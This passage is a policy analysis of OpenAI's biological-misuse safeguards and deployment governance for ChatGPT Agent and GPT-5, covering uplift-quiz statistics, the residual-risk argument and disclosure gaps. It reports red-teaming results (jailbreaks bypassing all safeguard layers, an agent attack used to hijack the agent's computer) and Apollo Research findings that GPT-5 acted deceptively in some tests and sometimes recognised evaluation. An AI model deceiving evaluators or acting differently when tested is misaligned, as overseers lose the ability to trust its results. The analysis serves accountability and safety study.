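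The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's American counterpart, also had early access to both products. OpenAI hasn't published what CAISI found about the biological safeguards. The vulnerabilities OpenAI described in September concerned ordinary computer security. CAISI could combine two of them with an attack on the AI agent to take over the computer ChatGPT Agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

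### What the novice quiz can show

All these testers were experts of some kind. To see how much ChatGPT Agent would help a novice, OpenAI ran a quiz on making abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax, a bacterial agent.

Red-teamers without a biosafety background first tried out the method. OpenAI then had a contractor recruit people trained in science or technology subjects other than biology. The participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT Agent. They then took two quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions and a 60-minute limit. In one, they could use search engines and other resources but no AI chatbot, and in the other they could also use a pre-release version of ChatGPT Agent. Graders awarded partial credit for specific and complete answers.

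The table shows the average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Topic | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

People with the agent scored 5.8 points higher on abrin and 0.9 points lower on anthrax. OpenAI concluded that the agent "did not have a large effect" in this setting.

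OpenAI based this conclusion on a test of whether the effect was greater than 0.6 in *Cohen's d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Most trials test whether an effect is greater than zero. Judging by the published intervals, an effect of 0.6 would be about 14 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. OpenAI calls this a large effect, though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

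The test gave p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so OpenAI found no evidence that the effect was greater than 0.6. OpenAI would very probably have reached the same result even if the agent had raised scores by 10 points, so the test doesn't show that the effect was zero.

To show that the effect was *smaller* than 0.6, OpenAI would have needed to run the opposite test. That test's p-values would be roughly one minus the published ones, or 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. So the data are evidence against a large effect, clearly for anthrax and only just for abrin. But they don't rule out a moderate one. The published intervals run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on abrin, and from a loss of about 13 to a gain of about 11 on anthrax.

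On abrin, individual scores varied about twice as much among people who had the agent as among those who didn't, so the average may also understate how much it helped some of them. The agent may have refused to help some participants, who wasted their time, while helping others a lot. OpenAI would then need to worry about the most successful users, since a determined attacker is more likely to resemble them than the average contractor. It didn't publish the individual scores, which would show whether this happened.

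The quiz also can't show why participants gained little from ChatGPT Agent. They used a protected version, which may have refused to help or may have had little to add to a search engine. The difference matters because a jailbreak would remove only the refusals. OpenAI could have told the two explanations apart by giving a third group the helpful-only version.

The test conditions also differed greatly from those in OpenAI's threat model. Participants had an hour per quiz instead of weeks or months, and the quizzes covered anthrax and abrin, neither of which is a respiratory virus. Participants answered written questions, whereas the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had to make experiments work. OpenAI acknowledges that the quiz is "not a perfect proxy for real world conditions" and says it offers "some additional reassurance".

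## How OpenAI argued that the remaining risk was small enough

SAG found the safeguards sufficient for both releases, but OpenAI hasn't published the group's reasoning. The ChatGPT Agent card reports the result in one sentence, which says that the internal Safeguards Report "informed SAG's finding that these safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The GPT-5 card repeats the sentence and adds "under our Preparedness Framework". Neither card gives a vote, date or conditions, or mentions whether any member disagreed.

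Outsiders can examine only a short passage near the end of each card, where OpenAI explains why it believes the remaining risk is acceptable. The passage is part of a public summary, so SAG may have relied on reasons that OpenAI left out, or doubted some that it included. The two passages have nearly the same wording, even though GPT-5 was a different model and OpenAI was also selling access to it through the API.

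### The argument in outline

OpenAI reasons roughly as follows:

1. Attackers would mainly try to cause severe harm by questioning the model persistently, which would take weeks or months.
2. To keep getting dangerous answers for that long, they would need a universal jailbreak.
3. Universal jailbreaks will be hard to find.
4. OpenAI may ban people who try to get dangerous content, and may report extreme cases to the police.
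5. If a universal jailbreak becomes public, OpenAI expects to hear of it and fix it.

OpenAI does not say outright that an attacker would need a universal jailbreak. It writes only that preventing such jailbreaks "has been the core area of focus for our work" because attacks take so long.

OpenAI also concedes that someone might discover an unknown universal jailbreak after release. This is hard to reconcile with the robustness claim earlier in the same cards that users "cannot cause severe harm" through the pathways in the threat model, and the concession is more believable. It also means that a lot depends on bans and repairs working after the other protections have failed.

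### Does an attack require weeks of questions?

OpenAI's estimate of weeks or months comes from its study of how an attacker might acquire or modify a respiratory virus. Outside experts helped build and check the threat model, and the estimate is their judgment about how attackers would behave, not a measurement. Nikki Teran is a consultant at NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Her mostly favourable article, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, therefore overstates the evidence when it says OpenAI "discovered" this timescale.

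The judgment is sensible for novices, but the argument holds only if the questioning, as well as the attack, lasts for weeks. Someone might ask everything in a few days and then spend two months in the lab, which would give OpenAI far less time to notice.

Better models make this more likely. Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours with ChatGPT Agent and found that it handled complex, multi-part requests better than earlier models did. According to OpenAI, it could cover background knowledge, experimental design, protocols and practical help in a single interaction. If an attacker can get in one exchange what used to take several, they leave fewer traces.

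The estimate fits people with training even less well. OpenAI named help for experts as one of its two pathways to harm, but it doesn't discuss experts separately when it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It did have some relevant evidence from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences. The company's biosecurity and chemistry experts tested whether ChatGPT Agent without its protections could help design new biological threats. They found that it summarized published research well but gave no significant advantage over existing resources in designing a new threat that was both feasible and dangerous.

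This is reassuring about new threats, but OpenAI's expert pathway concerns known ones, including modified versions. The most worrying user may also be someone between a novice and a virologist. The seven experts who tried ChatGPT Agent thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. These people already have laboratory skills, so they would need fewer answers than a novice, but they have more to learn than a specialist. To stop one of them, OpenAI would have to block individual answers, because there might be no long pattern of questions to detect.

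### Does an attacker need a universal jailbreak?

The tests of GPT-5's API support this step. The biologists found one practically useful jailbreak per 127 hours of work. An attacker who needed 20 such answers, and had to find a new jailbreak for each, would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. An attacker who found a universal jailbreak could use it for all 20. The comparison is rough, since one narrow jailbreak might yield several useful answers, but it shows why OpenAI concentrated on universal ones.

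An attacker might also not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's list of weaknesses someone might exploit included gaps in its content policy, hijacked accounts and misuse of the agent's tools. If the policy allows a dangerous answer, the model will give it to anyone who asks. OpenAI treats part of this problem as a separate risk, which it accepted.

### Is finding one hard enough?

OpenAI says discovering a universal jailbreak "will be challenging", but doesn't say how challenging or for whom. UK AISI got past every layer of GPT-5's protections, but it had privileged access, so an ordinary attacker would probably take longer.

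UK AISI later reported that the better protected of two systems took more than seven hours of expert work to bypass. That is enough to put off a curious user but very little to someone who plans to spend months on a weapon. Over those months, OpenAI could notice the attacker, but the attacker could also keep looking for a way past the safeguards.

Bans are supposed to make that search risky, but an attacker who loses one account can use what they learned on the next. OpenAI did not publish how often it bans people before they succeed or how often banned people come back, and a reader would need both figures to judge this part of the argument.

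### A jailbreak that nobody publishes

OpenAI specifies that it expects to find and respond to "publicly discovered" jailbreaks. People who break AI systems for fun, credit or a bounty often publish what they find or report it to the company, but someone planning a biological attack would have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret.

*Rapid Response* (2024), a study of how developers can repair their defences after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak, concludes that to prevent real misuse this way, developers must identify new jailbreaks before malicious actors exploit them and must then update their systems quickly. It adds that the value of the approach depends heavily on the threat model. A repair can't take back answers that an attacker already has, so it helps most when each answer does little damage alone.

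OpenAI can try to find a private jailbreak by looking for signs of jailbreaking in its own traffic. But a jailbreak that gets past every layer has, by definition, evaded the automated systems that would normally flag it. OpenAI might still catch the user through a careless message, or an outside researcher might find and report the same weakness. Otherwise, the jailbreak could keep working until an unrelated update broke it.

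*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), published two months before ChatGPT Agent's release, describes how a developer could argue that its protections are good enough. It points out that people who mean no harm may find jailbreaks and share them publicly, and that novices may then use them to do harm. A public jailbreak may therefore reach many attackers before the developer fixes it, whereas a private one may reach a single attacker but last for months.

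If an attack takes weeks or months, as OpenAI assumes, a private jailbreak is more dangerous than a public one. If OpenAI repaired a public jailbreak within five days, a novice who needed 60 days of help would lose access long before finishing, whereas a private jailbreak might last the full 60 days. Yet OpenAI's strongest response, the bug bounty and rapid repairs, is for public jailbreaks.

Very few people probably have both the skill to find a universal jailbreak and the wish to cause mass death. That may be the best reason to think the risk is low, though it depends on how few dangerous people there are rather than on the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't make this argument in either card.

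### The risks OpenAI accepted

After the main argument, OpenAI lists four further risks for each release. Three appear on both lists.

| Accepted risk | Release | OpenAI's reason for accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gray areas: experts disagree about what to restrict, so some dangerous content may get through | Both | The policy is cautious and more likely to block harmless requests |
| Gradual leakage: users may ask for a little more detail each time, or combine harmless pieces from several sessions | Both | Novices gained no "significant uplift" in a test |
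| Visible trajectory: content may appear briefly in the agent's steps or reasoning summary before the system blocks the final answer | ChatGPT Agent | Such content is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm |
| Trusted access: vetted customers may misuse the less restricted version or fail to protect it | Both | Access conditions are strict, and OpenAI vets applicants |
| The API: OpenAI may not know whether a developer or one of its users is behind a dangerous request | GPT-5 | OpenAI has automated and manual ways to tell them apart |

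OpenAI's reason for accepting **policy gray areas** has some support, since both ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning monitor were sometimes too cautious in tests. But a policy that is too strict in most places can still be too loose in a few. If OpenAI left any of the testers' 16 high-scoring submissions unpatched because its policy allowed them, the risk score and the content policy conflict in those cases.

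For **gradual leakage**, OpenAI relied on its quiz about abrin and anthrax. An hour-long quiz is poor evidence of this because participants had no chance to build up information over many sessions. OpenAI also made a stronger claim here than in its account of the test, where it reported no "large effect". Here it said the quiz demonstrated that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift".

OpenAI repeats this reason word for word in the GPT-5 card, although it had run the quiz on ChatGPT Agent and reported no new one for GPT-5. There was some reason to reuse the result, since the two models had similar abilities in biology and GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers to the experts' prompts. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where an older model might have refused, and someone trying to extract information gradually would use a series of such answers. GPT-5 was also available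 through the API, where OpenAI may know less about who is asking. A new quiz on GPT-5 would have tested whether these changes mattered.

The **visible trajectory** risk is specific to how ChatGPT Agent works. Users can watch the agent's steps, so they might see some content before the monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI believes little of this would be actionable, which is plausible for short summaries, but it reports no measurements. The GPT-5 list omits this risk, even though API users may sometimes read the beginning of an answer before the monitor stops it.

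OpenAI called the risk from **trusted access** "minimal" while it was still building the program, so it could judge its plans for vetting customers but not how well the vetting worked. Teran asked what process would ensure that qualified researchers got access while keeping security strong. The program also matters to the expert pathway, since many of its customers would be trained biologists receiving detailed answers that OpenAI withholds from everyone else. OpenAI could delay the program if the vetting proved inadequate, though, so it did not have to settle this risk before either launch. The GPT-5 list still refers to the safety of "the agent system", which suggests that OpenAI reused its earlier text without much revision.

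OpenAI says that red teaming "validated" its system for distinguishing developers from their users in the API. The published tests don't show this, because they measured whether the protections block dangerous answers, not whether OpenAI could tell who had asked for them. This is the least supported item on either list based on the public evidence, though OpenAI may have run such a test without publishing it.

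### Weaknesses OpenAI already knew about

OpenAI's main argument covers "previously unknown" universal jailbreaks. In that passage, OpenAI doesn't mention the jailbreak it was still patching when it released GPT-5, or explain why it didn't need to finish the patch first.

FAR.AI's findings raise a similar problem. OpenAI promised to strengthen the system after the release and added that "any unaddressed vulnerabilities are outlined in the residual risk section." The public card has no section with that name, and the closest match, the passage on sufficiency, doesn't name any specific vulnerability found by FAR.AI or anyone else.

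There are at least three possible explanations. OpenAI may have fixed everything serious before publication, though its promise of later improvements makes this less likely. It may have thought that the general warning about unknown jailbreaks was enough. Or the sentence may refer to the internal Safeguards Report, which must assess residual risk, and OpenAI may have copied the sentence into the public summary without noticing that it referred to something missing there. In that case, SAG saw a list that was not made public.

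OpenAI has good reason to keep such a list private. Attackers who read about an unfixed weakness would know where to begin, and even learning which layer failed might save them days of work. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding details that could help "bad actors get around our safeguards", and the framework allows it to redact public reports for safety.

But OpenAI could have published the number of serious vulnerabilities still open at launch, whether any was universal, and when it expected to fix them, without giving attackers much practical help. In the introduction to the framework, OpenAI promised to explain how it would "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". It can't show outsiders that if it leaves out the known failures and gives no indication of how many there are.

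### What the argument leaves out

OpenAI gives no probability that its models will contribute to a biological attack and no estimate of the expected harm. It describes the remaining risks with words such as "low", "limited" and "minimal", which it never defines.

Such estimates were available by the summer of 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The predictions were for 2028, and participants also estimated the risk under different safeguards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language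 models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

OpenAI could have used such numbers to estimate the remaining risk. If the annual risk of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, and an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the increase would mean about 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. Safeguards that removed 90% of the additional risk would leave 120 of those deaths and safeguards that removed 99% would leave 12, yet "sufficiently minimize" could describe either result. The figures cover AI models in general and depend on assumed abilities, so they aren't estimates for ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.

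OpenAI also didn't publish its efficacy thresholds, the minimum results it is supposed to set under its framework. The cards contain two figures that OpenAI set in advance: the topical classifier had to catch at least 95% of biology content, and the novice quiz tested for an effect above 0.6. OpenAI doesn't call either one an efficacy threshold. It gives no minimum for the reasoning monitor, which provided much of the protection, or for the speed of bans and repairs. The monitor caught 83.8% of the hard examples, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch if it had caught only 75%.

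The third omission is the baseline risk from other companies' models, which SAG must consider when it judges safeguards. The GPT-5 card includes some of the necessary data. On a text-only version of SecureBio's virology test, GPT-5 scored 46.0% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 45.8%. On the molecular biology test, GPT-5 scored 48.0% and Grok 4 scored 51.7%. Microsoft's testers also described the harmful content they obtained from GPT-5 as generally comparable to what existing models produced.

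OpenAI didn't use any of this to argue that its release would add little danger. That makes its public case harder to make, because the safeguards have to be good enough however careless its rivals are. But SAG may still have given the comparison with rivals some weight in private.

### Is a qualitative judgment good enough?

*An Example Safety Case* shows what a more quantitative argument might look like. The developer first estimates how many dangerous requests an attacker would need to complete, choosing a high number to be cautious. It then measures how much effort the safeguards add and feeds the results into an *uplift model*, which estimates how much the AI system increases the risk. The developer can also simulate attackers who start at different times and a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats the safeguards. In the worst case, where no repair is possible, the developer restricts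 access to the system quickly enough to keep the risk low.

OpenAI's argument has many of the same parts, but it has no numbers and no last resort. OpenAI says it may ban users, suspend developers, patch its monitors and retrain the model, but it doesn't say it would withdraw ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 if a universal jailbreak spread and the repairs failed. It might well withdraw them, but a stated plan would have given SAG and the public a reason for confidence that didn't depend on every jailbreak being fixable.

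There are good reasons not to demand numbers. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a rate, or knows how many people would attempt one. An uplift model has to fill these gaps with guesses, and small changes in those guesses can greatly change the result. A precise figure might look more trustworthy than the judgment behind it. A company could also adjust its assumptions until it got the figure it wanted.

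Later evidence gives some support to this scepticism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of Active Site's novice trial, which Hong and colleagues reported. It found that experts in biosecurity and virology were less accurate than *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events. This is a reason for caution about relying on the median expert's 1.5%.

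In the same exercise, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the trial's results, and their forecasts moved closer together. They also predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Numerical estimates let others see how far new evidence should change a forecast. If OpenAI calls a risk "low" both before and after a trial, others can't tell whether the results changed its assessment.

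*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 policy, had already identified the underlying problem. It approved of the general approach to misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI could have answered that objection with a qualitative argument, without estimating the probability of catastrophe. It could have said how many hours of expert effort a universal jailbreak should require, how quickly it should ban someone searching for one, and how long fixing one should take. All three resemble measures that OpenAI suggests in the framework.

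OpenAI promises in the framework to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they "are not working as expected". It hasn't published what it expected, so only people inside the company can tell when that condition is met, and it is hard for anyone else to know when the argument has failed.

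## What was published, and how leadership acted

OpenAI's framework requires it to publish information about each major release. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI published a lot about its tests and safeguards, but almost nothing about how SAG and the company's leadership reached their decisions.

### The duties and the disclosures

For a major release, OpenAI must publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each Tracked Category, its reasoning for the deployment decision, and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If the model is "beyond a High threshold", OpenAI must also describe its safeguards. It may redact or summarize these disclosures where necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property.

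The table compares these duties with the two system cards. The entries about SAG and leadership refer to the cards' biology sections, where OpenAI explains its decisions.

| Information | Must OpenAI publish it? | ChatGPT Agent card | GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of testing | Yes | Published, with "select results" for safeguards | Published, with "select results" for safeguards |
| Capability evaluations in each Tracked Category | Yes | Published | Published |
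| Reasoning for the deployment decision | Yes | Partly published | Partly published |
| Safeguards | Yes, if the model is beyond High | Summary | Summary, with some details only in the earlier card |
| SAG's recommendation to treat the model as High | Not explicitly | Published | Published |
| SAG's finding that the safeguards were sufficient | Not explicitly | One sentence | One sentence |
| SAG's recommendation to release the model | Not explicitly | Absent | Absent |
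| Full Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Not explicitly | Absent | Absent |
| SAG's members, meeting dates, votes, dissent and conditions | Not explicitly | Absent | Absent |
| Who accepted the remaining risk | Not explicitly | Absent | Absent |

OpenAI arguably published more about its safeguards than it had to. It said it was treating both models as High but never claimed that either had crossed the High threshold, so a company that wanted to disclose less could have argued that the duty to describe safeguards didn't apply.

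The reasoning for the deployment decision is the weakest match. OpenAI explained why it treated ChatGPT Agent as High and why it thought the remaining risk was small, but not why it chose this form of release. SAG can recommend offering a model to fewer people, for instance, but neither biology section mentions whether anyone considered this. OpenAI also doesn't explain why it opened GPT-5 to API developers at launch instead of waiting to see how the safeguards held up in ChatGPT.

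OpenAI alone decides whether a redaction is necessary. The UK AI Security Institute saw more than the public did, but it was testing the safeguards, not auditing SAG's decision.

OpenAI published each card on the day it launched the product, so the public couldn't comment on the safety case before OpenAI acted on it. OpenAI can also revise a card after launch. The current GPT-5 card cites research from 2026 in a section on monitoring the model's reasoning, so it has changed since OpenAI published it in August 2025. Revisions can make a card more useful, but they make it harder to establish what OpenAI claimed at launch.

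### What can be inferred about SAG's decision

OpenAI didn't break its disclosure policy by leaving out SAG's members, votes and full reports, because the policy doesn't mention them.

OpenAI also never states in the biology sections that SAG recommended releasing the models. It reports that SAG recommended treating them as High and found the safeguards sufficient. The framework puts that finding and a recommendation to release in the same option, so SAG very probably recommended both releases. But OpenAI could have published the same sentence if SAG had attached conditions, such as a deadline for fixing a weakness.

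In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI labels the ordinary version that SecureBio tested "July 13" and the helpful-only version "July 26". These labels suggest that if SAG waited for SecureBio's results on the helpful-only version, it had at most 12 days to consider them and finish its review before GPT-5 launched on 7 August.

A short review could still have been careful, because SAG had assessed much the same safeguards for ChatGPT Agent a few weeks earlier. It may also have had enough other evidence to judge GPT-5's capability before SecureBio finished. Meeting dates would show which results SAG had when it made its finding.

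### Leadership's part

OpenAI released both models, so the chief executive or a designee presumably approved them and accepted the remaining risk. Leadership also appears to have followed SAG's advice on capability, because OpenAI says it implemented the safeguards "in accord with the SAG recommendation" to treat each release as High.

OpenAI doesn't say who made either decision. In both cards, it writes that "we" believe the risk is sufficiently minimized. "We" could mean the staff who compiled the Safeguards Report, SAG or the leadership, and these groups have different jobs. If the safeguards failed, an outsider couldn't tell from the cards whose judgment had been wrong.

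Neither biology section records a disagreement between SAG and leadership. This is weak evidence that they agreed on everything, because OpenAI has no duty to publish disagreements. Zico Kolter testified that the board's safety committee had twice formally requested delays. His testimony became public only through a lawsuit, and outsiders still don't know which models he meant.

Two approvals are also weak evidence about SAG's independence. A strict group that rejected one in five releases would still approve two in a row 64% of the time (0.8²), so the two approvals in summer 2025 are only about 1.6 times as likely from a group that approves everything. A case in which SAG objected and leadership had to respond would be much more informative, but as far as the cards show, that didn't happen with either release.

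In June 2025, before the launches, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that 99% or "even one in 100,000 performance" wouldn't be good enough for detecting and preventing harmful use. He said OpenAI needed "near perfection", and that human monitoring and enforcement would have to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed.

OpenAI's published tests can't show that it reached this standard. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts without a single failure:

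(1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Gray Swan's participants made 28,367 attempts to jailbreak GPT-5. Even if the monitor would have blocked every jailbreak they found, that was only about a tenth of the number of attempts needed.

Heidecke was describing what the whole system would need, but he didn't call it a condition for launch. If leadership applied a lower standard when it approved the two releases, OpenAI hasn't published that standard either.

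### The board committee's review

On 18 June 2025, a month before ChatGPT Agent's launch, OpenAI wrote that the Safety and Security Committee "has reviewed our approach" to biological safeguards. This is the clearest public record of the committee's involvement.

OpenAI added in a footnote that the review of a high-risk launch could mean delaying a release, limiting who could use the model or turning off some features, "even if it disappoints users".

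The committee considered biological safeguards before either launch, but it reviewed a general approach. Approving a plan to use monitors is different from deciding whether a particular monitor works well enough. The committee also couldn't have seen the results of SecureBio's July tests of GPT-5 at the time of that review.

The biology sections of the two cards don't mention the committee. The framework lets the committee review decisions but doesn't require it to, so it may have left both releases to management, or it may have reviewed them in detail without OpenAI saying so publicly.

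### Were the required security controls in place?

The framework lists security practices that OpenAI must follow for any High model. Each card covers security in a short passage, most of which repeats OpenAI's June post almost word for word.

| Practices required for High | What the cards' security passages cover |
|---|---|
| Security threat models, with regular reviews | A threat intelligence team, but no account of the threat models |
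| Several layers of defence, such as encryption and separated networks | Layered defence, in general terms |
| Strict limits on access, with multi-factor logins and regular audits | "Access control", without details |
| Secure software development and checks on suppliers | Nothing specific |
| Continuous monitoring, fixing of weaknesses and simulated attacks | Monitoring and response teams, but no test results |
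| Independent audits, with key findings summarized publicly | Nothing |

*ChatGPT Agent*, the AI Lab Watch post, called the security disclosure "one vacuous paragraph". It said OpenAI probably believed it was meeting its High standard but had never explicitly said so, claiming only to have activated the "associated safeguards", which might not include security. The post added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

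OpenAI's framework lists "safeguards" and "security controls" as separate requirements for High models, but elsewhere defines safeguards as "safety and security controls". OpenAI probably meant both safety and security controls in the cards, since its policy requires both, but the sentence there is ambiguous.

One of OpenAI's three main safety claims, access control, depends on security. OpenAI published at least some test results for its claims about blocking and catching malicious users, but none for its protection against theft.

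OpenAI has good reason not to describe its defences in detail, but it could have stated that it met the High standard and said who had checked. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is more specific. It lists encryption of unreleased model weights and a requirement for several people to approve access. It also lists outside certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor checks how well a company's controls worked over a period of time. These disclosures are useful, but they describe the company's security in 2026 and don't prove which protections were in place when ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 launched.

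### Did a High biology model need a misalignment report?

A misaligned model might cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's framework is unclear about whether the company must address this danger for a model that is High only in biology.

The framework's main table requires security controls and safeguards against misuse for a model treated as High in biology. A separate table covers "Research Categories", abilities that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track for every release. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to realize a High-level threat. Under this category, OpenAI writes that it will "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model has High or Critical capabilities in *any* Tracked Category.

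Read literally, that sentence applies to any High biology model. But it appears in the row on long-range autonomy, so OpenAI may have meant it only for models that also have that ability. This narrower reading fits the rest of the document better, because the cybersecurity row in the main table explicitly requires safeguards against misalignment and the biology row doesn't. The sentence also looks less like a firm rule because its column is headed "Potential response".

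Treating the two fields differently makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking might disable the systems that monitor it, while one that is good at biology would still need people or laboratory equipment to make anything.

Still, writing a misalignment report needn't have been difficult. OpenAI's framework lists several claims that such a report could include, and one is that the model can't carry out the necessary tasks by itself. To support that claim, OpenAI would have had to test the model's autonomy. *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment for that release and for apparently not measuring autonomy, even though the company's plans depended on it. The criticism is fair, because the product's main attraction was that it could browse the web and run code on its user's behalf.

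OpenAI published more for GPT-5, including results from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. Apollo ran 26 evaluations designed to provoke deception. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 acted deceptively about 4% of the time, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

Apollo also found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized it was being tested, and saw some evidence that this affected its behaviour. That could matter in biology because a model that hid its abilities during tests would seem less dangerous than it was. Apollo's results don't show that GPT-5 did this in the biology tests.

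OpenAI published these results in an update on *sandbagging*, which covers models that behave differently in tests than in real use. The company's public summary of the Safeguards Report doesn't discuss misalignment, so it is unclear whether SAG considered the subject when it judged the biological safeguards.

A related ambiguity caused a dispute in 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had apparently released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. The group argued that this broke California's SB 53.

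OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report released with the model. The framework partly supports OpenAI's position, because it describes the danger of a hacking model bypassing OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the same table row then lists safeguards against misalignment without repeating that condition, so the Midas Project's reading was reasonable too.

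In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

Both disputes concern cybersecurity, so they don't show that OpenAI broke a rule on biology. But they show that the unclear sentence is a problem, because a company that explains what its rules meant only after a release can usually find an interpretation under which it complied.

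### What OpenAI must disclose now

ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 came out before SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, became law. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with that law and with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

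The new framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Only the new framework would cover a biological attack that killed 200 people and did limited economic damage.

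OpenAI didn't make its biological capability levels stricter to match. The middle of its three tiers has almost the same definition as High, and the top tier has almost the same definition as Critical. OpenAI now has to consider smaller attacks, but it still treats the same kind of ability as a warning sign.

The table shows what the two frameworks would require for a release like ChatGPT Agent.

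| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and safeguards | OpenAI publishes information, which it may redact | OpenAI writes a model report and publishes details at launch |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | OpenAI publishes its reasoning for the decision | OpenAI documents a justification, including when it might stop holding |
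| New evidence after launch | OpenAI reviews safeguards that aren't working as expected | OpenAI updates the report for models covered by EU law if the evidence materially undermines its justification |
| SAG's advice | OpenAI documents it internally | It informs the justification |
| Who is responsible | The chief executive or a designee makes the decision | OpenAI names the companies responsible for compliance in the US and EU |

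The most useful addition is the requirement to document the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may fail. For ChatGPT Agent, these might have included evidence that attackers could get what they needed in days instead of weeks, or a universal jailbreak that OpenAI couldn't repair quickly. Recording such conditions would make it harder for staff to explain away bad news after a launch.

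However, OpenAI has promised to document this justification but has not committed to publishing it in full. It says it will publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reports, so the public could still get a summary like those of 2025, without the conditions.

For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must also keep its reports up to date. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that new evidence has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk, it will complete another risk assessment and update the report as appropriate. A serious incident or further training that materially changes the model's abilities could trigger this. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether an update is needed. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month,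 or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

These rules go further than the 2025 framework, under which OpenAI promised to review failing safeguards but not to revise what it had published. But new jailbreaking methods can make an unchanged model more dangerous, and the six-month check might not catch this, because OpenAI could skip the update by citing the model's unchanged abilities. Any update would then depend on the separate rule about evidence that undermines OpenAI's justification.

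OpenAI must also assess the new framework at least once a year. It presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU code. It must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. Outsiders can therefore follow changes to the framework more easily than OpenAI's decisions under it.

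The new framework mentions SAG only briefly. Under it, SAG's recommendations help inform the justification for accepting a risk, outside experts may help SAG assess a release, and SAG may propose changes to the framework. This largely confirms Not For Private Gain's observation that OpenAI left out SAG's responsibility for judging capabilities and safeguards. For more detail on how it makes deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework that describes SAG's role. It is unclear whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable under SB 53 or only points readers to OpenAI's voluntary procedure.

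The new framework also has no list of required safeguards for each tier. The Midas Project could base its complaint on a specific line in the cybersecurity row of the Preparedness Framework, but in the new framework OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to acceptable levels. If OpenAI released another High biology model with a weak monitor, a critic would have to show that the protection was inappropriate, which is much harder than showing that a required safeguard was missing.

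## How the judgment was reused and rechecked for later models

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5 and has released new models frequently since. Repeating the full biological review for each one would be slow and often pointless, so the framework lets OpenAI rely on earlier work, though it is hard to know when that work still applies.

### When a release needs a fresh review

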